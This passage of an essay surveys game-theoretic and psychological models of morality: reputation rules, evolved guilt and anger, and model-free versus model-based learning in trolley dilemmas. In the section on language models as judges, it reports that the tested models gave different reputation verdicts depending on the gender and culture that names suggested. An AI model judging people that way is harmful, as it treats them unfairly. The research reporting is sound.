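This has two solutions, h = 1 and h = 1/2. The first is perfect harmony, but any small disagreement grows. If donors sometimes fail to help when they meant to, only h = 1/2 remains, and players' choices about whom to help are no better than random. If intended help fails 1% of the time, the same method gives about 91% for simple standing and zero for image scoring.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) let each of the leading eight strategies compete with constant defectors and unconditional helpers. There were 50 players, and the recipient of help gained five times what the helper lost. Players saw 90% of the interactions between others and misread 5% of what they saw. Players who earned less tended to copy those who earned more.

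Defectors took over almost completely in four of the eight cases. Simple standing was used only 0.5% of the time, and stern judging 0.0%. In a fifth case the rule survived half the time, but its users considered everyone bad and helped nobody. The most successful rule was consistent standing, which was used 89.1% of the time. It differs from stern judging only when both players have bad reputations. The donor can then regain a good reputation by helping, whereas under stern judging the donor has to refuse.

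Simple standing does well in Sigmund's calculation but very poorly in Hilbe and colleagues' model, because only the latter includes defectors. When defectors are common they often meet each other, and a bad person who refuses to help another bad person becomes good. In a population with equal numbers of all three types, players using simple standing considered 31% of the defectors good, compared with 50% for players using stern judging.

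Consistent standing is only a partial success. Cooperation mostly stayed below 70% even when the rule was common, because people took a long time to settle one disagreement and made new mistakes in the meantime. Further simulations suggested that slightly different rules could invade a population that followed it. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) still described the stability of cooperation under private assessment as an open question.

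### Restoring agreement

One remedy is to make opinions public again. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models an institution that assesses people and broadcasts its verdicts. An institution of the right size and strictness can sustain at least as much cooperation as stern judging, whichever of the usual rules the society follows. This result assumes that everyone accepts the broadcast and does not explain why they would trust the institution.

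Gossip could have the same effect without an institution. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even though they had all witnessed the same events. People in their own model don't communicate, so the model may exaggerate how quickly opinions drift apart. But Nowak and Sigmund warn that people can use gossip to spread false rumours.

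Generosity is the most intuitive remedy. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* considers two kinds: sometimes helping a person with a bad reputation, and sometimes overlooking an act that the rule counts as bad. Laura Schmid, a co-author of the 2018 study, found in her doctoral thesis that generosity didn't solve the leading eight's problems with noisy information.

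Schmid had more success with reputations on a finer scale than good or bad, so that one misjudgment doesn't ruin a person's reputation. According to *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, the finer scale helps populations using four of the rules recover from a disagreement more often and more quickly. However, the scale shouldn't be too fine.

Observers could also decline to judge the hard case. Under the "staying" rule that Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Ruth's reputation stays the same whatever she does to Sam. Staying is one of the leading eight, and in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, players used it 24.4% of the time, far less often than consistent standing but much more often than stern judging.

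### Language models as judges

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested which assessment rule language models apply. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help, and asked whether that person deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about people in Ruth's position. Most fell somewhere between image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Nearly all the models also gave different verdicts depending on the gender and cultural background that the characters' names suggested, which no assessment rule in this literature takes into account.

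Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that used such verdicts. When everyone shared the same opinions, cooperation reached about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Llama's verdicts, which were close to stern judging, produced the most cooperation when opinions were shared but almost none when they were private. With private opinions, cooperation held up moderately well under the verdicts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were close to image scoring. When the researchers instructed some of the models to maximise cooperation, their verdicts moved towards image scoring.

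Those models are now several generations old. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) tests newer ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges of players in groups of three. Their verdicts were often too tolerant. When exactly one of a good player's two partners was bad, the models only occasionally accepted the good player's refusal to cooperate, so free riders could exploit a population that relied on their judgements. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language models play the game themselves, as self-interested agents who spread reputations through gossip instead of relying on a central record.

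### What "good" means in these models

Ohtsuki and Iwasa offered their leading eight as one solution to the definition of goodness "from an evolutionary viewpoint". Here, "good" is a label for those who should receive help, and a rule for assigning it succeeds if it sustains cooperation. Replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with "blue" and "green" would not change any of the calculations.

The label doesn't show why anyone acted. Nowak and Sigmund observe that people who help only to protect their own score have very different intentions from altruists, but the effect is the same. The label also doesn't depend on what the cooperation is for. If members of a price-fixing cartel help loyal members and cut off anyone who helps a cheat, they are using stern judging, and they may keep their cartel going for years.

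Fairness to the person being judged doesn't count either, unless it affects cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund call shunning "grossly unfair", since Ruth would get a bad name whatever she did to Sam. Yet shunning won a computer tournament of short games in which players sometimes misread each other. Whether sustaining cooperation makes a rule right is a separate, normative question, and Nowak and Sigmund had to use a standard from outside the model to call shunning unfair.

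## Simulations in which guilt and anger evolve

In Skyrms's cake-cutting model, a greedy player who joins a population of fair players earns nothing and soon dies out. Real people also resent someone who takes two thirds of a cake, but the model doesn't represent resentment. In *Games Social Animals Play*, Kitcher (1999) objected that Skyrms had at best explained why people conform to arrangements that we call just. Some modellers have since tried to address this by giving their agents guilt or anger.

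### Acting as if moral

A fair player loses out when someone else demands too much cake, but also when a faster neighbour gets to a fruit tree first. Kitcher argued that a theory of how our concept of justice arose should explain why we treat the first case as an offence and the second as bad luck. The simulations explain the behaviour but not what Kitcher called the "superstructure of concepts and principles" that people use to appraise it.

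In *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, D'Arms (2000) complained that people who offer evolutionary explanations of morality tend to say very little about what morality is. D'Arms proposed a conception of morality based on sanctions, such as punishment and feelings of guilt, and argued that Skyrms's model does not fit it. If players stop making greedy demands because they get low payoffs, they don't need to feel guilty, since noticing the low payoffs would be enough to make them stop.

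Alexander made a stronger objection in the 2007 book, which also applied to the book's own simulations. People who punish a cheat usually want to, and enjoy seeing the cheat get what he deserves. Alexander argued that no evolutionary game model could capture this, because all that matters in such a model is agents' actions and payoffs. A modeller can add a psychological variable called "how good it is to punish", but it is still only part of a rule for choosing actions. Alexander wanted to know "why people really punish", and thought these models could show only how people come to act as if they were punishing.

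Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, imagines a world whose inhabitants have no moral motives. Every morning they recite their rules for the day, such as punishing anyone who shares unevenly, and remind themselves that these rules serve their interests. An evolutionary model of punishment would fit their world as well as it fits ours.

### Guilt as a cost

Guilt is a good test for modellers because it looks like a disadvantage. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) point out in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* that people who feel guilty readily accept punishment and even punish themselves. Any model of how guilt evolved has to explain how such people could prosper.

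Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent a guilt level g, which starts at zero and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it counts as wrong. In their model, the only wrong is defecting in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Once g reaches the agent's threshold G, the agent can lower it by 1 by giving up γ points from its score, which represents an apology or self-punishment. The partner gains nothing from this, and the lower score makes other agents less likely to copy the agent.

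Pereira and colleagues mostly compared agents with G = 0, which feel guilty as soon as they defect, with agents with an infinite G, which never feel guilty. An agent that cooperates loses c, and its partner gains b. With b = 2 and c = 1, each agent gains 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 and the defector gains 2.

In the first version of the model, agents feel guilty about defecting whatever their partner does. Suppose such an agent plays ten rounds against one who always defects and never feels guilty. Both defect in the first round. The guilty agent then loses γ to guilt and cooperates for the other nine rounds, losing another 9, while the defector gains 18. Defectors took over the population at every value of γ.

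In the second version, agents feel guilty only if their partner cooperated or is also paying for guilt. They go on defecting against a defector who shows no guilt, and lose nothing. When two of these agents meet, both defect, both pay γ, and both cooperate for the remaining nine rounds, so each ends up with 9 − γ. Guilt can now spread, provided that

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

where Ω is the number of rounds. In the example, γ must be between 1 and 9. If guilt costs less than 1, it pays to feel guilty and keep defecting, since the partner sees the guilt and starts cooperating. If it costs more than 9, guilty agents lose more by repenting than they gain from the cooperation that follows.

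With γ = 1.1, the simulated population spent about two thirds of its time dominated by agents who defect, feel guilty and reform, and most of the rest dominated by defectors. But these guilty agents were the most common type only when γ was between about 1 and 1.5, a much narrower range than the formula suggests. The formula covers only contests with agents who keep defecting. Agents who always cooperate lose no payoff to guilt, and by a similar calculation they have the advantage over guilty agents whenever γ is greater than c. So any γ high enough to keep out insincere penitents also lets in unconditional cooperators, whom defectors then exploit.

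A higher threshold narrows the range further. Agents with G = 3 defect four times before they reform, which lowers the upper limit on γ from 9 to 6. They also cooperate less, so cooperation was highest at the lowest threshold at which guilty agents were still common.

Pereira and colleagues also included agents who are capable of guilt but always cooperate. These agents never lose γ, so they earn the same as unemotional cooperators against every opponent, and the model can't explain why evolution would favour one over the other. This is a serious limitation, because guilt is supposed to affect behaviour largely in advance, by making people avoid acts they would feel guilty about. The result also supports Alexander's objection, since two agents with different emotions count as the same strategy when they behave alike.

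### The price of watching others

Agents in the second version of the model need to know whether their partner feels guilty, and they learn this at no cost. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, added a social cost, γs, for the effort of finding out. They published the work in 2025 as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*. Their model has six strategies, which the table describes under plain names instead of abbreviations.

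| Strategy | What it does | When it feels guilty about defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Always cooperates | Never defects |
| Defector | Always defects | Never |
| Social penitent | Defects until it feels guilty, then cooperates | Only if the partner cooperated or feels guilty too |
| Non-social penitent | Defects once, then cooperates | Always |
| Social backslider | Always defects | Only if the partner cooperated or feels guilty too |
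| Non-social backslider | Always defects | Always |

Cimpeanu and colleagues compared strategies in pairs by working out which would earn more in a population split equally between the two. In a large population, the higher-earning strategy is also more likely to replace the other than to be replaced by it. The examples below use ten rounds with b = 2, c = 1 and γs = 0.5. Social agents lose γs in every round in which they defect.

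Two social penitents each lose γ + 0.5 in the first round and then gain 9, for a total of 8.5 − γ. Against a defector, a social penitent defects in all ten rounds and loses 0.5 each time, for a total of −5. The defector gets 0 against either type. Social penitents therefore do better in an evenly split population if (8.5 − γ) − 5 > 0, that is, if γ < 3.5.

Non-social backsliders set the lower limit on γ. They feel guilty after every defection, so a social penitent who meets one repents and cooperates, while the backslider goes on defecting. Over ten rounds the backslider nets 18 − 10γ and the penitent loses 9.5 + γ. Two backsliders each lose 10γ against each other. When payoffs against both types are added, social penitents do better than backsliders if −1 − 2γ is greater than 18 − 20γ, which requires γ to be above about 1.06.

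The two limits move closer together as the social cost γs rises, and above γs = 0.72 no value of γ satisfies both. A larger benefit from cooperation makes the limits much easier to satisfy. With b = 4 and γs = 0.5, social penitents have the advantage over defectors up to γ = 21.5.

Even within these limits, social penitents are vulnerable to non-social ones. The next table shows what each type earns over ten rounds when γ = 2.

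| | Meets social penitent | Meets non-social penitent | Meets defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social penitent** | 6.5 | 6.5 | −5 |
| **Non-social penitent** | 7 | 7 | −11 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 18 | 0 |

When there are no defectors, paying attention to a partner's guilt lowers a penitent's payoff by 0.5 with no benefit, so non-social penitents gradually replace social ones. If a defector then appears, it earns 18 from each non-social penitent, and defectors take over. Social penitents can then replace the defectors, which restarts the cycle. This last step is the hardest because a lone social penitent among defectors earns −5 per partner while the defectors earn 0. Social penitents earn more than defectors only once they make up about 43% of the population, and until then they can spread only by chance.

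In simulations with 100 agents who could all meet one another, social guilt did well only if γs was small, and it was most common when γ was close to c. Non-social guilt never became established, because defectors exploited it too easily.

### Guilt among neighbours

Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed agents on networks, where they played only against their neighbours and tended to copy neighbours who scored higher. One network was a square grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each. The other had 1,000 agents with an average of four neighbours each, and was "scale-free", meaning that a few agents had many neighbours and most had only a few. Each simulation began with equal shares of the six strategies and ran for a million steps.

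On the grid with b = 2, social penitents dominated when γ was between about 1 and 8 and γs was no more than 0.1. Non-social penitents also survived in some numbers when γs was higher and γ was moderate. Non-social penitents did better on the scale-free network with b = 4, where they were common at almost every combination of costs and raised cooperation above the level on the grid.

The reason is much the same as for fair bargainers on a grid. On a straight border between non-social penitents and defectors, with b = 4 and γ = 1, a penitent earns 26 from each of three fellow penitents and loses 10 to one defector, for a total of 68. The defector across the border can exploit only one penitent and earns 36, so it is likely to copy the penitent. With b = 2, the penitent earns 14 and the defector 18, so the border moves toward the penitents.

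These results offer only a limited explanation of guilt. On the grid with b = 4, plain cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs, so interaction between neighbours could sustain cooperation without guilt. Guilt made the most difference where cooperation was less rewarding. Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* notes that the simulations also don't explain how guilt first appeared, since they include guilty agents from the start. Rosenstock, who took no part in the study, told the magazine that a single simulation can't support strong conclusions, but described this one as "an exploration of the possibility space".

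The agents in these models also never make mistakes. Penitents defect in the first round with every new partner because that is their strategy. People usually feel guilty about something they wish they hadn't done. We wouldn't consider someone especially conscientious if they wronged each new acquaintance once and then apologised.

### Apologies and people who fake them

Rosenstock and O'Connor built a model in which players can do wrong by accident, because in each round every player has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what they intended. After each round, the game has a 95% chance of continuing, so it lasts 20 rounds on average. Players each get a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

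Players who use a strategy called the grim trigger cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for the rest of the game. A single accidental defection therefore ends the cooperation for good. Guilt-prone players use the same strategy, except that they apologise when they defect by accident and forgive partners who apologise. This lets two guilt-prone players go back to cooperating after an accident.

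Fakers, who always defect and always apologise, can exploit guilt-prone players' forgiveness. If every fake apology worked, a faker would earn a payoff of 3 per round from a guilt-prone partner, minus what it loses by apologising, while two guilt-prone players earn about 2 each. Apologising would then have to reduce a player's payoff by about 1 to make faking unprofitable. An honest player can bear this loss much more easily, because one apology secures a long period of cooperation. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare two people who have each stolen a cupcake. One wants to stay on good terms with the baker, while the other plans to steal another cupcake tomorrow and would soon have to apologise again.

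Fakers also do worse if people can sometimes see through them. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, starting from different mixes of guilt-prone players, fakers, cooperators and defectors. Every population ended up either all guilt-prone or all defecting. When 95% of fake apologies worked, guilt-prone players won most often if apologizing reduced a player's payoff by 0.4. When 90% worked, the best reduction was 0.2. If fakers succeeded much less often than that, reducing the payoff for apologizing only hurt the guilt-prone players. Guilt did best when fakers lost more by apologizing than honest people did, as they might if their victims found them unconvincing and demanded more.

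Guilt here makes an apology believable, which a bare rule of cooperation can't do. But Rosenstock and O'Connor state that "guilt-prone" describes a way of behaving, and that their model does not represent anyone's emotions. O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, had already connected the behaviour to the emotion. If a kind of behaviour is advantageous in certain conditions, and guilt causes that behaviour in humans, then guilt is advantageous in those conditions too. A different emotion, or calculation without emotion, could have produced the same behaviour. Rosenstock and O'Connor reply that giraffes could also have found another way to eat, but a biologist can still explain their long necks by the leaves they reach.

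I think this reply is fair as far as it goes.

It relies on ample psychological evidence that guilt leads people to apologise and make amends. It doesn't explain why evolution produced guilt instead of something else with the same effects, and it assumes that players who apologise sincerely also forgive.

All of these models also treat wrongdoing as a matter between two parties. Kitcher thought this kind of simplification was a more serious problem for Skyrms than the missing resentment. Among our ancestors, as among chimpanzees today, an individual's success probably depended on allies, who watched how it treated others and preferred partners who were strong, reliable and undemanding. A weak animal might benefit from accepting small shares because others would then choose it more often. Guilt could similarly have helped individuals by reassuring onlookers, but the models leave out that benefit.

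Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that designers could build guilt into artificial agents to make them more cooperative. Rosenstock doubts that the simulations carry over so easily to AI. She told Science News that "it's basically free" for a present-day chatbot "to say I'm sorry". It is hard to say what an AI could verifiably give up, apart from money. In Rosenstock's model, fakers do best when apologies require no sacrifice and usually succeed.

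### Defining morality by its emotions

Volkov accepts that earlier models left out something important, but rejects Alexander's claim that all such models must do so. Volkov starts by choosing a definition of morality, as D'Arms had asked modellers to do, and adopts emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. On a simple version of this view, an act belongs to the moral domain if it tends to arouse emotions such as guilt and anger.

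The definition has obvious exceptions. Someone may feel nothing about a wrong they did twenty years ago, and may feel intense shame about tripping in front of a person they fancy, though tripping isn't a moral matter. Volkov replies that any definition of morality may have exceptions, and that emotionism doesn't have to be correct for the argument to work. Alexander claimed that no plausible conception of morality could be modelled, so one reasonable counterexample is enough to refute the claim.

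The next step is to describe emotions by their function, as psychologists often do. Anger, for instance, responds to unfair treatment and inclines people to correct the offender. A program can represent such a link, which can influence an agent without determining what it does. Volkov gives the example of citizens whom a dictatorship forces to inform on their neighbours. They behave badly, but they feel terrible guilt and want to stop, so they clearly still have a morality.

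To show that such a model is possible, Volkov simulated 200 agents on a network, only some of them capable of anger. Each agent began with six neighbours, and Volkov then rewired a tenth of the links at random. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Volkov ran the simulation 100 times for 10,000 rounds each.

When someone defects against an angry agent, the agent's payoff falls by an amount that represents distress. If the agent cooperated, it may also punish the defector. Punishing lowers the defector's payoff by 2 and the agent's own by 0.5, but the satisfaction of punishing adds to the agent's payoff. In one set of runs, distress was set at 1 and satisfaction at 2. An angry cooperator who punished a defector then got 1 − 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the defector got 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 that each would have got from mutual cooperation.

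Agents could change their strategy and, less often, switch between the angry and unemotional types, depending on which type was doing better among their neighbours. With the values just given, angry and unemotional cooperators coexisted. With distress at 0.1 and satisfaction at 1.5, some angry agents cooperated and others defected. By Volkov's definition, only the second population was completely moral, even though some of its members defected, because the first included unemotional cooperators.

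### Does the anger model answer Alexander?

Volkov calls the simulation "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger and offers it only as a proof of concept. It is particularly weak as an account of evolution. Volkov compares agents' switching between types to natural selection, but the payoffs that lead them to switch seem to include the satisfaction of revenge. Without distress and satisfaction, a cooperator who punishes a defector is left with 0.5, while one who doesn't punish keeps 1. Punishment may still benefit the punisher indirectly by discouraging defectors, but unemotional cooperators nearby would share that benefit without losing any payoff. Counting the pleasure of punishing as a gain in fitness therefore assumes much of the answer to the original puzzle, which was how an urge to punish could survive when acting on it lowers an agent's payoff. The guilt models are stricter, because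 guilt lowers an agent's score and has to make up the loss through better cooperation.

A better simulation could fix this, so the philosophical argument should be considered separately. Volkov concedes that the model contains no feelings, but doubts that it makes sense to ask a modeller for them. On this view, moral emotions are puzzling because they so often lead people to act against their own interests, and a functional model can address that.

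Alexander's other point was that anyone can read a model with extra psychology as a model of behaviour alone. Volkov agrees, but argues that this reading becomes far-fetched because the anger variable would then correspond to nothing in the world. Volkov tries to show this with the people who recite their rules every morning, asking what in their world could correspond to an angry agent who refrains from punishing because the prospects are poor.

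A fairly easy answer is that one of the morning rules could be to punish cheats with a certain probability and to hold back when the prospects are poor. Someone who followed it would behave just like Volkov's angry agent without wanting revenge. Volkov expects this kind of reading to become less plausible as models become more realistic, but complexity alone won't settle whether an agent feels anger. A bank's fraud-detection software can use hundreds of signals before it freezes an account, but people don't think it is angry.

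Whether Volkov's reply succeeds therefore depends on what Alexander was asking for. If wanting to punish is just having an internal state with the right causes and effects, a sufficiently detailed model could include it, and Alexander was wrong to rule this out. If it also involves feeling something, Volkov has changed what is being explained. Volkov makes this change openly and with good reason, and it gives D'Arms the definition that earlier modellers failed to provide. But a reader who rejects the functional account of emotion has no reason to think Volkov has answered Alexander's question.

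Kitcher's objection is harder to answer in the case of the anger model, even on Volkov's own terms. Angry agents suffer distress whenever a partner defects, even if they defected too. Their anger is a reaction to being worse off, whether or not they were treated unjustly. The assessment rules in models of indirect reciprocity do make this kind of distinction, since under stern judging a refusal to help counts against someone only if the other person deserved help. An agent whose anger depended on such a judgment would come closer to resentment, although the modeller would still have chosen the rule that determines who deserves what.

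## Experiments on how people learn moral values

The agents in the guilt and anger simulations either start out with their emotions or copy them from more successful agents. Children, by contrast, probably come to dislike hurting people by finding out what happens when they do it. Psychologists have modelled this process with the prediction-error rule and tested the models in experiments on people, using electric shocks and imaginary railway accidents.

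### Learning from distress

The psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that most children find it unpleasant to see someone cry or suffer, without being taught to. Hitting and insulting people tend to make them cry, so children come to find those acts unpleasant too. Blair used this account to explain psychopathy. Psychopaths react less than other people to signs of distress, and they also have trouble learning to avoid acts that turn out badly. Both differences make them less likely to acquire the usual aversion.

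This explains why people dislike causing harm, but many would still harm one person to save several, which seems to take some calculation. In 2013, two psychologists tried to explain both tendencies with a distinction from machine learning.

In model-free learning, the learner attaches value directly to an act according to how it turned out before, as the prediction-error rule does when it updates the value of an act. In model-based learning, the learner values an act by working out its likely consequences from a model of how the world works. The difference shows when circumstances change. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing it after eating its fill, because pressing has acquired a value of its own. In other conditions a full rat stops, as expected if it was pressing the lever to get food.

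In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) proposed that people use both model-free and model-based systems in moral judgement. Fiery Cushman published a very similar theory the same year. On this view, aversion to harmful acts reflects model-free learning, and weighing up outcomes reflects model-based learning. People who go by their learned aversions will often agree with deontologists, who judge acts by rules such as "do not kill", while people who work out the consequences will tend to agree with consequentialists, including utilitarians.

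### The switch and the footbridge

The main test for both theories is how people respond to trolley cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people think it is permissible to flip the switch. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, says about 90% think it is wrong to push the man.

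Joshua Greene had attributed the difference to an emotional reaction to pushing, which competes with reasoning about the number of lives. Cushman thought this division between emotion and reasoning was too crude. People who want to save the five have to care about them as well as count them, and an emotional reaction to pushing requires some processing that distinguishes pushing from flipping a switch. Cushman therefore distinguished the systems by whether they assign value to acts or to outcomes.

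A model-based evaluation compares five deaths with one, so it favours sacrificing one person in both the switch and footbridge cases. The model-free value of an act depends on how similar acts have turned out before, regardless of what the story says will happen this time. Most people have pushed someone in a playground, or seen someone do it in a film, and it usually ended with someone crying or being told off, but flipping a switch has no such history. The two valuations therefore conflict in the footbridge case but not in the switch case, which would explain why the footbridge case seems harder and why people judge it differently.

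People judge it worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than to cause the same harm as a side effect, even when nobody touches the victim, so a dislike of pushing can't fully explain their judgments. Cushman proposes that choosing a goal is itself an act and can acquire a value like any other act. For example, someone making a sandwich sets the subgoal of getting cheese, which acquires value because choosing it has worked before. The plan in the footbridge case includes the subgoal of harming a person, while the plan in the switch case only requires diverting a trolley. People who have pursued the subgoal of harming someone have usually met with distress or punishment.

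Some of the best evidence for model-free aversion comes from pretend violence. In a 2012 experiment that Ayars describes, Cushman and colleagues had people smack a baby doll against a table and point a fake gun at the experimenter. The participants knew the acts were harmless, but their blood vessels still constricted, which is a sign of aversion. People reacted less when they only watched. Since watchers can also imagine what a gunshot usually does, the aversion seems to be tied to performing the act.

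Few people have ever shot anyone or pushed a man off a bridge, so most cannot have learned the values of these actions by performing them. Crockett suggests that people could learn them by observing others, or that the model-based system could train the model-free one by running through imaginary cases. Both suggestions are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because researchers could explain almost any aversion by appealing to imagined experience.

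### Crockett's third system

Pavlovian reactions are automatic responses to things that people expect to be good or bad. People can learn what to expect, but the reactions, such as approaching or holding back, are fixed. Crockett included a Pavlovian system alongside the other two. Someone who thinks about screams and blood may become less inclined to act, and in the trolley cases not acting means letting the five die.

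In Crockett's model, each system assigns a value to each option. The model adds up these values and converts the totals into probabilities of choosing each option. This helps explain why people accept flipping a switch that opens a trapdoor under the man on the bridge much more readily than pushing him, although the outcome is the same. The model-based values are equal in the two cases, so the difference must come from the other two systems. Pushing people has led to worse results in the past than flipping switches, and physical contact probably makes the victim's fear and injuries easier to imagine.

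Crockett also uses the Pavlovian system to explain why people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect. People tend to break off a train of thought when it reaches something unpleasant, which psychologists call pruning, and so give less weight to whatever comes after it. Suppose saving five people counts as +5 and killing one as −1, and pruning halves the weight of the unpleasant event and everything that follows from it.

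| | Value of flipping the switch without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| **Side track (death is a side effect)** | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| **Trapdoor (death is the means)** | −1 + 5 = 4 | 0.5 × (−1 + 5) = 2 |

In the side-track case, diverting the trolley saves the five whether or not it hits anyone, so pruning reduces only the weight of the death. In the trapdoor case, the five survive because the trolley hits the man, so pruning also halves the value of saving them.

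Crockett cites supporting evidence from medicine and pharmacology. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to combine model-free and model-based values, are less likely than others to reject harming someone by physical contact. Boosting serotonin, which researchers have linked to Pavlovian reactions, makes people more likely to reject it. Stress has a similar effect, and it also shifts people from model-based to model-free control. These findings fit the theory, but most of them could also fit Greene's simpler contrast between emotion and reasoning. A more specific test of the theory has to measure how people learn.

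### The two-step task

Model-free and model-based learners usually make the same choices. Researchers distinguish between them with the two-step task, in which a choice sometimes leads to an unexpected state.

In a simple version, a person chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to place X 70% of the time and to place Y the other 30%, while option B does the reverse. Each place has its own chance of producing a good outcome, and these chances change gradually, so the person must keep learning.

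Suppose all values start at 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.2, and a good outcome counts as 1, as in the earlier example of the child praised for sharing toys. The person chooses A, the rare transition takes them to Y, and the outcome is good. A model-free learner credits the choice of A, whose value rises to 0.6, while B stays at 0.5. A model-based learner credits place Y instead. The value of Y rises to 0.6, X stays at 0.5, and the learner then works out what each option is worth:

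A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The model-free learner is now more likely to choose A again, while the model-based learner is more likely to switch to B, which is the better way to get back to Y. After a common transition, both would tend to repeat a successful choice.

Researchers therefore record how often people repeat their last choice. If people repeat it more after good outcomes regardless of the transition, they are learning in a model-free way. If the effect of the outcome depends on whether the transition was common or rare, that is a sign of model-based learning. Most people show some of both, so researchers estimate a weight w, from 0 for purely model-free to 1 for purely model-based, and use it to average the two sets of values. In the example, B's average value exceeds A's only if w is above about 0.71.

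### Sparing other people pain

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, used a more elaborate version of the task with electric shocks. Participants tried to avoid shocks for themselves in some blocks of trials and for a stranger in others. They had met the stranger only by waving a gloved hand around a door. They understood that they and the stranger would each receive a tenth of their accumulated shocks at the end. The analysis covered 9,792 choices by 36 people.

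The participants learned in both ways. The average model-based weight was 0.55 when they chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger, so they relied more on model-free learning when the stranger was at risk. The difference in behaviour is small. In the worked example, A would end up ahead of B by 0.023 with a weight of 0.55 and by 0.037 with a weight of 0.45. Lockwood and colleagues report a standardised effect size of 0.40. If individual differences follow a bell curve, about two people in three lean further towards model-free learning when a stranger is at risk. With only 36 participants, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.74.

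The difference between participants' choices for a stranger and for themselves came from trials after a shock, when they were quicker to abandon a choice that had hurt the stranger than one that had hurt themselves. After trials without a shock, there was no clear difference. This suggests that participants weren't just making less effort for the stranger, since inattention should have made them respond less to the stranger's shocks. The model-free approach also didn't harm the stranger, since simulations showed that purely model-free and purely model-based players would accumulate about the same number of shocks.

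Participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventral striatum, which earlier studies had linked to learning from rewards, tracked prediction errors in much the same way whether the shock would go to the participant or to someone else. Learning to spare others therefore seems to rely partly on the same brain mechanisms as learning to protect oneself, although part of the thalamus responded differently in the two cases.

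Lockwood and colleagues also compared the results with participants' moral judgements. Those who most strongly rejected harming one person to help several were more model-free when choosing for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), as Cushman and Crockett would expect. But another comparison went against the theory. Participants judged 23 harmful acts that differed in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. If model-free learning produces an aversion to acts themselves, the judgements of people who rely on it should depend especially on how unpleasant an act is to perform, but they depended more on the suffering it caused.

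Lockwood and colleagues reply that model-free learning in this task consists of reacting to recent harmful outcomes, so it makes sense that people who do it a lot are sensitive to outcomes in general. If so, the task measures something rather different from a lifelong aversion to pushing people. Both comparisons were exploratory and had too few participants to support strong conclusions.

### Reasoning and utilitarian verdicts

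The other half of the theory connects model-based learning with utilitarian verdicts. These verdicts are hard to interpret because someone who would push the man off the bridge may have weighed the lives carefully, or may not mind hurting people. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, distinguished these possibilities with pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, participants judge whether it is acceptable to experiment on animals to discover a life-saving drug, or to develop a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth. People who reject both show an aversion to harm. People who accept only the drug experiment are responding to the benefits, and those who accept both don't seem very bothered by the harm.

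Five of the eight studies used this method. People who scored higher on measures of reasoning gave more weight to the benefits on average, but were no more or less averse to harm. The measures included questionnaires about thinking style, tests of logic and, in four of the studies (about 1,100 people in total), versions of the two-step task. Patil and colleagues describe the evidence for a link with model-based learning in particular as only modest. The questionnaires and reasoning tests gave inconclusive results with ordinary dilemmas, which don't separate concern for benefits from indifference to harm.

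All of this evidence is correlational, so it can't show that reasoning leads people to utilitarian verdicts. Nyx Ng and colleagues had people reflect on reasons before judging dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reflection made people more sensitive to moral norms and had inconsistent effects on their sensitivity to consequences. This counts against the simple view that people weigh outcomes by reasoning and follow rules by habit, since they can also reason about rules, such as whether a promise binds them.

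### Learning which strategy to trust

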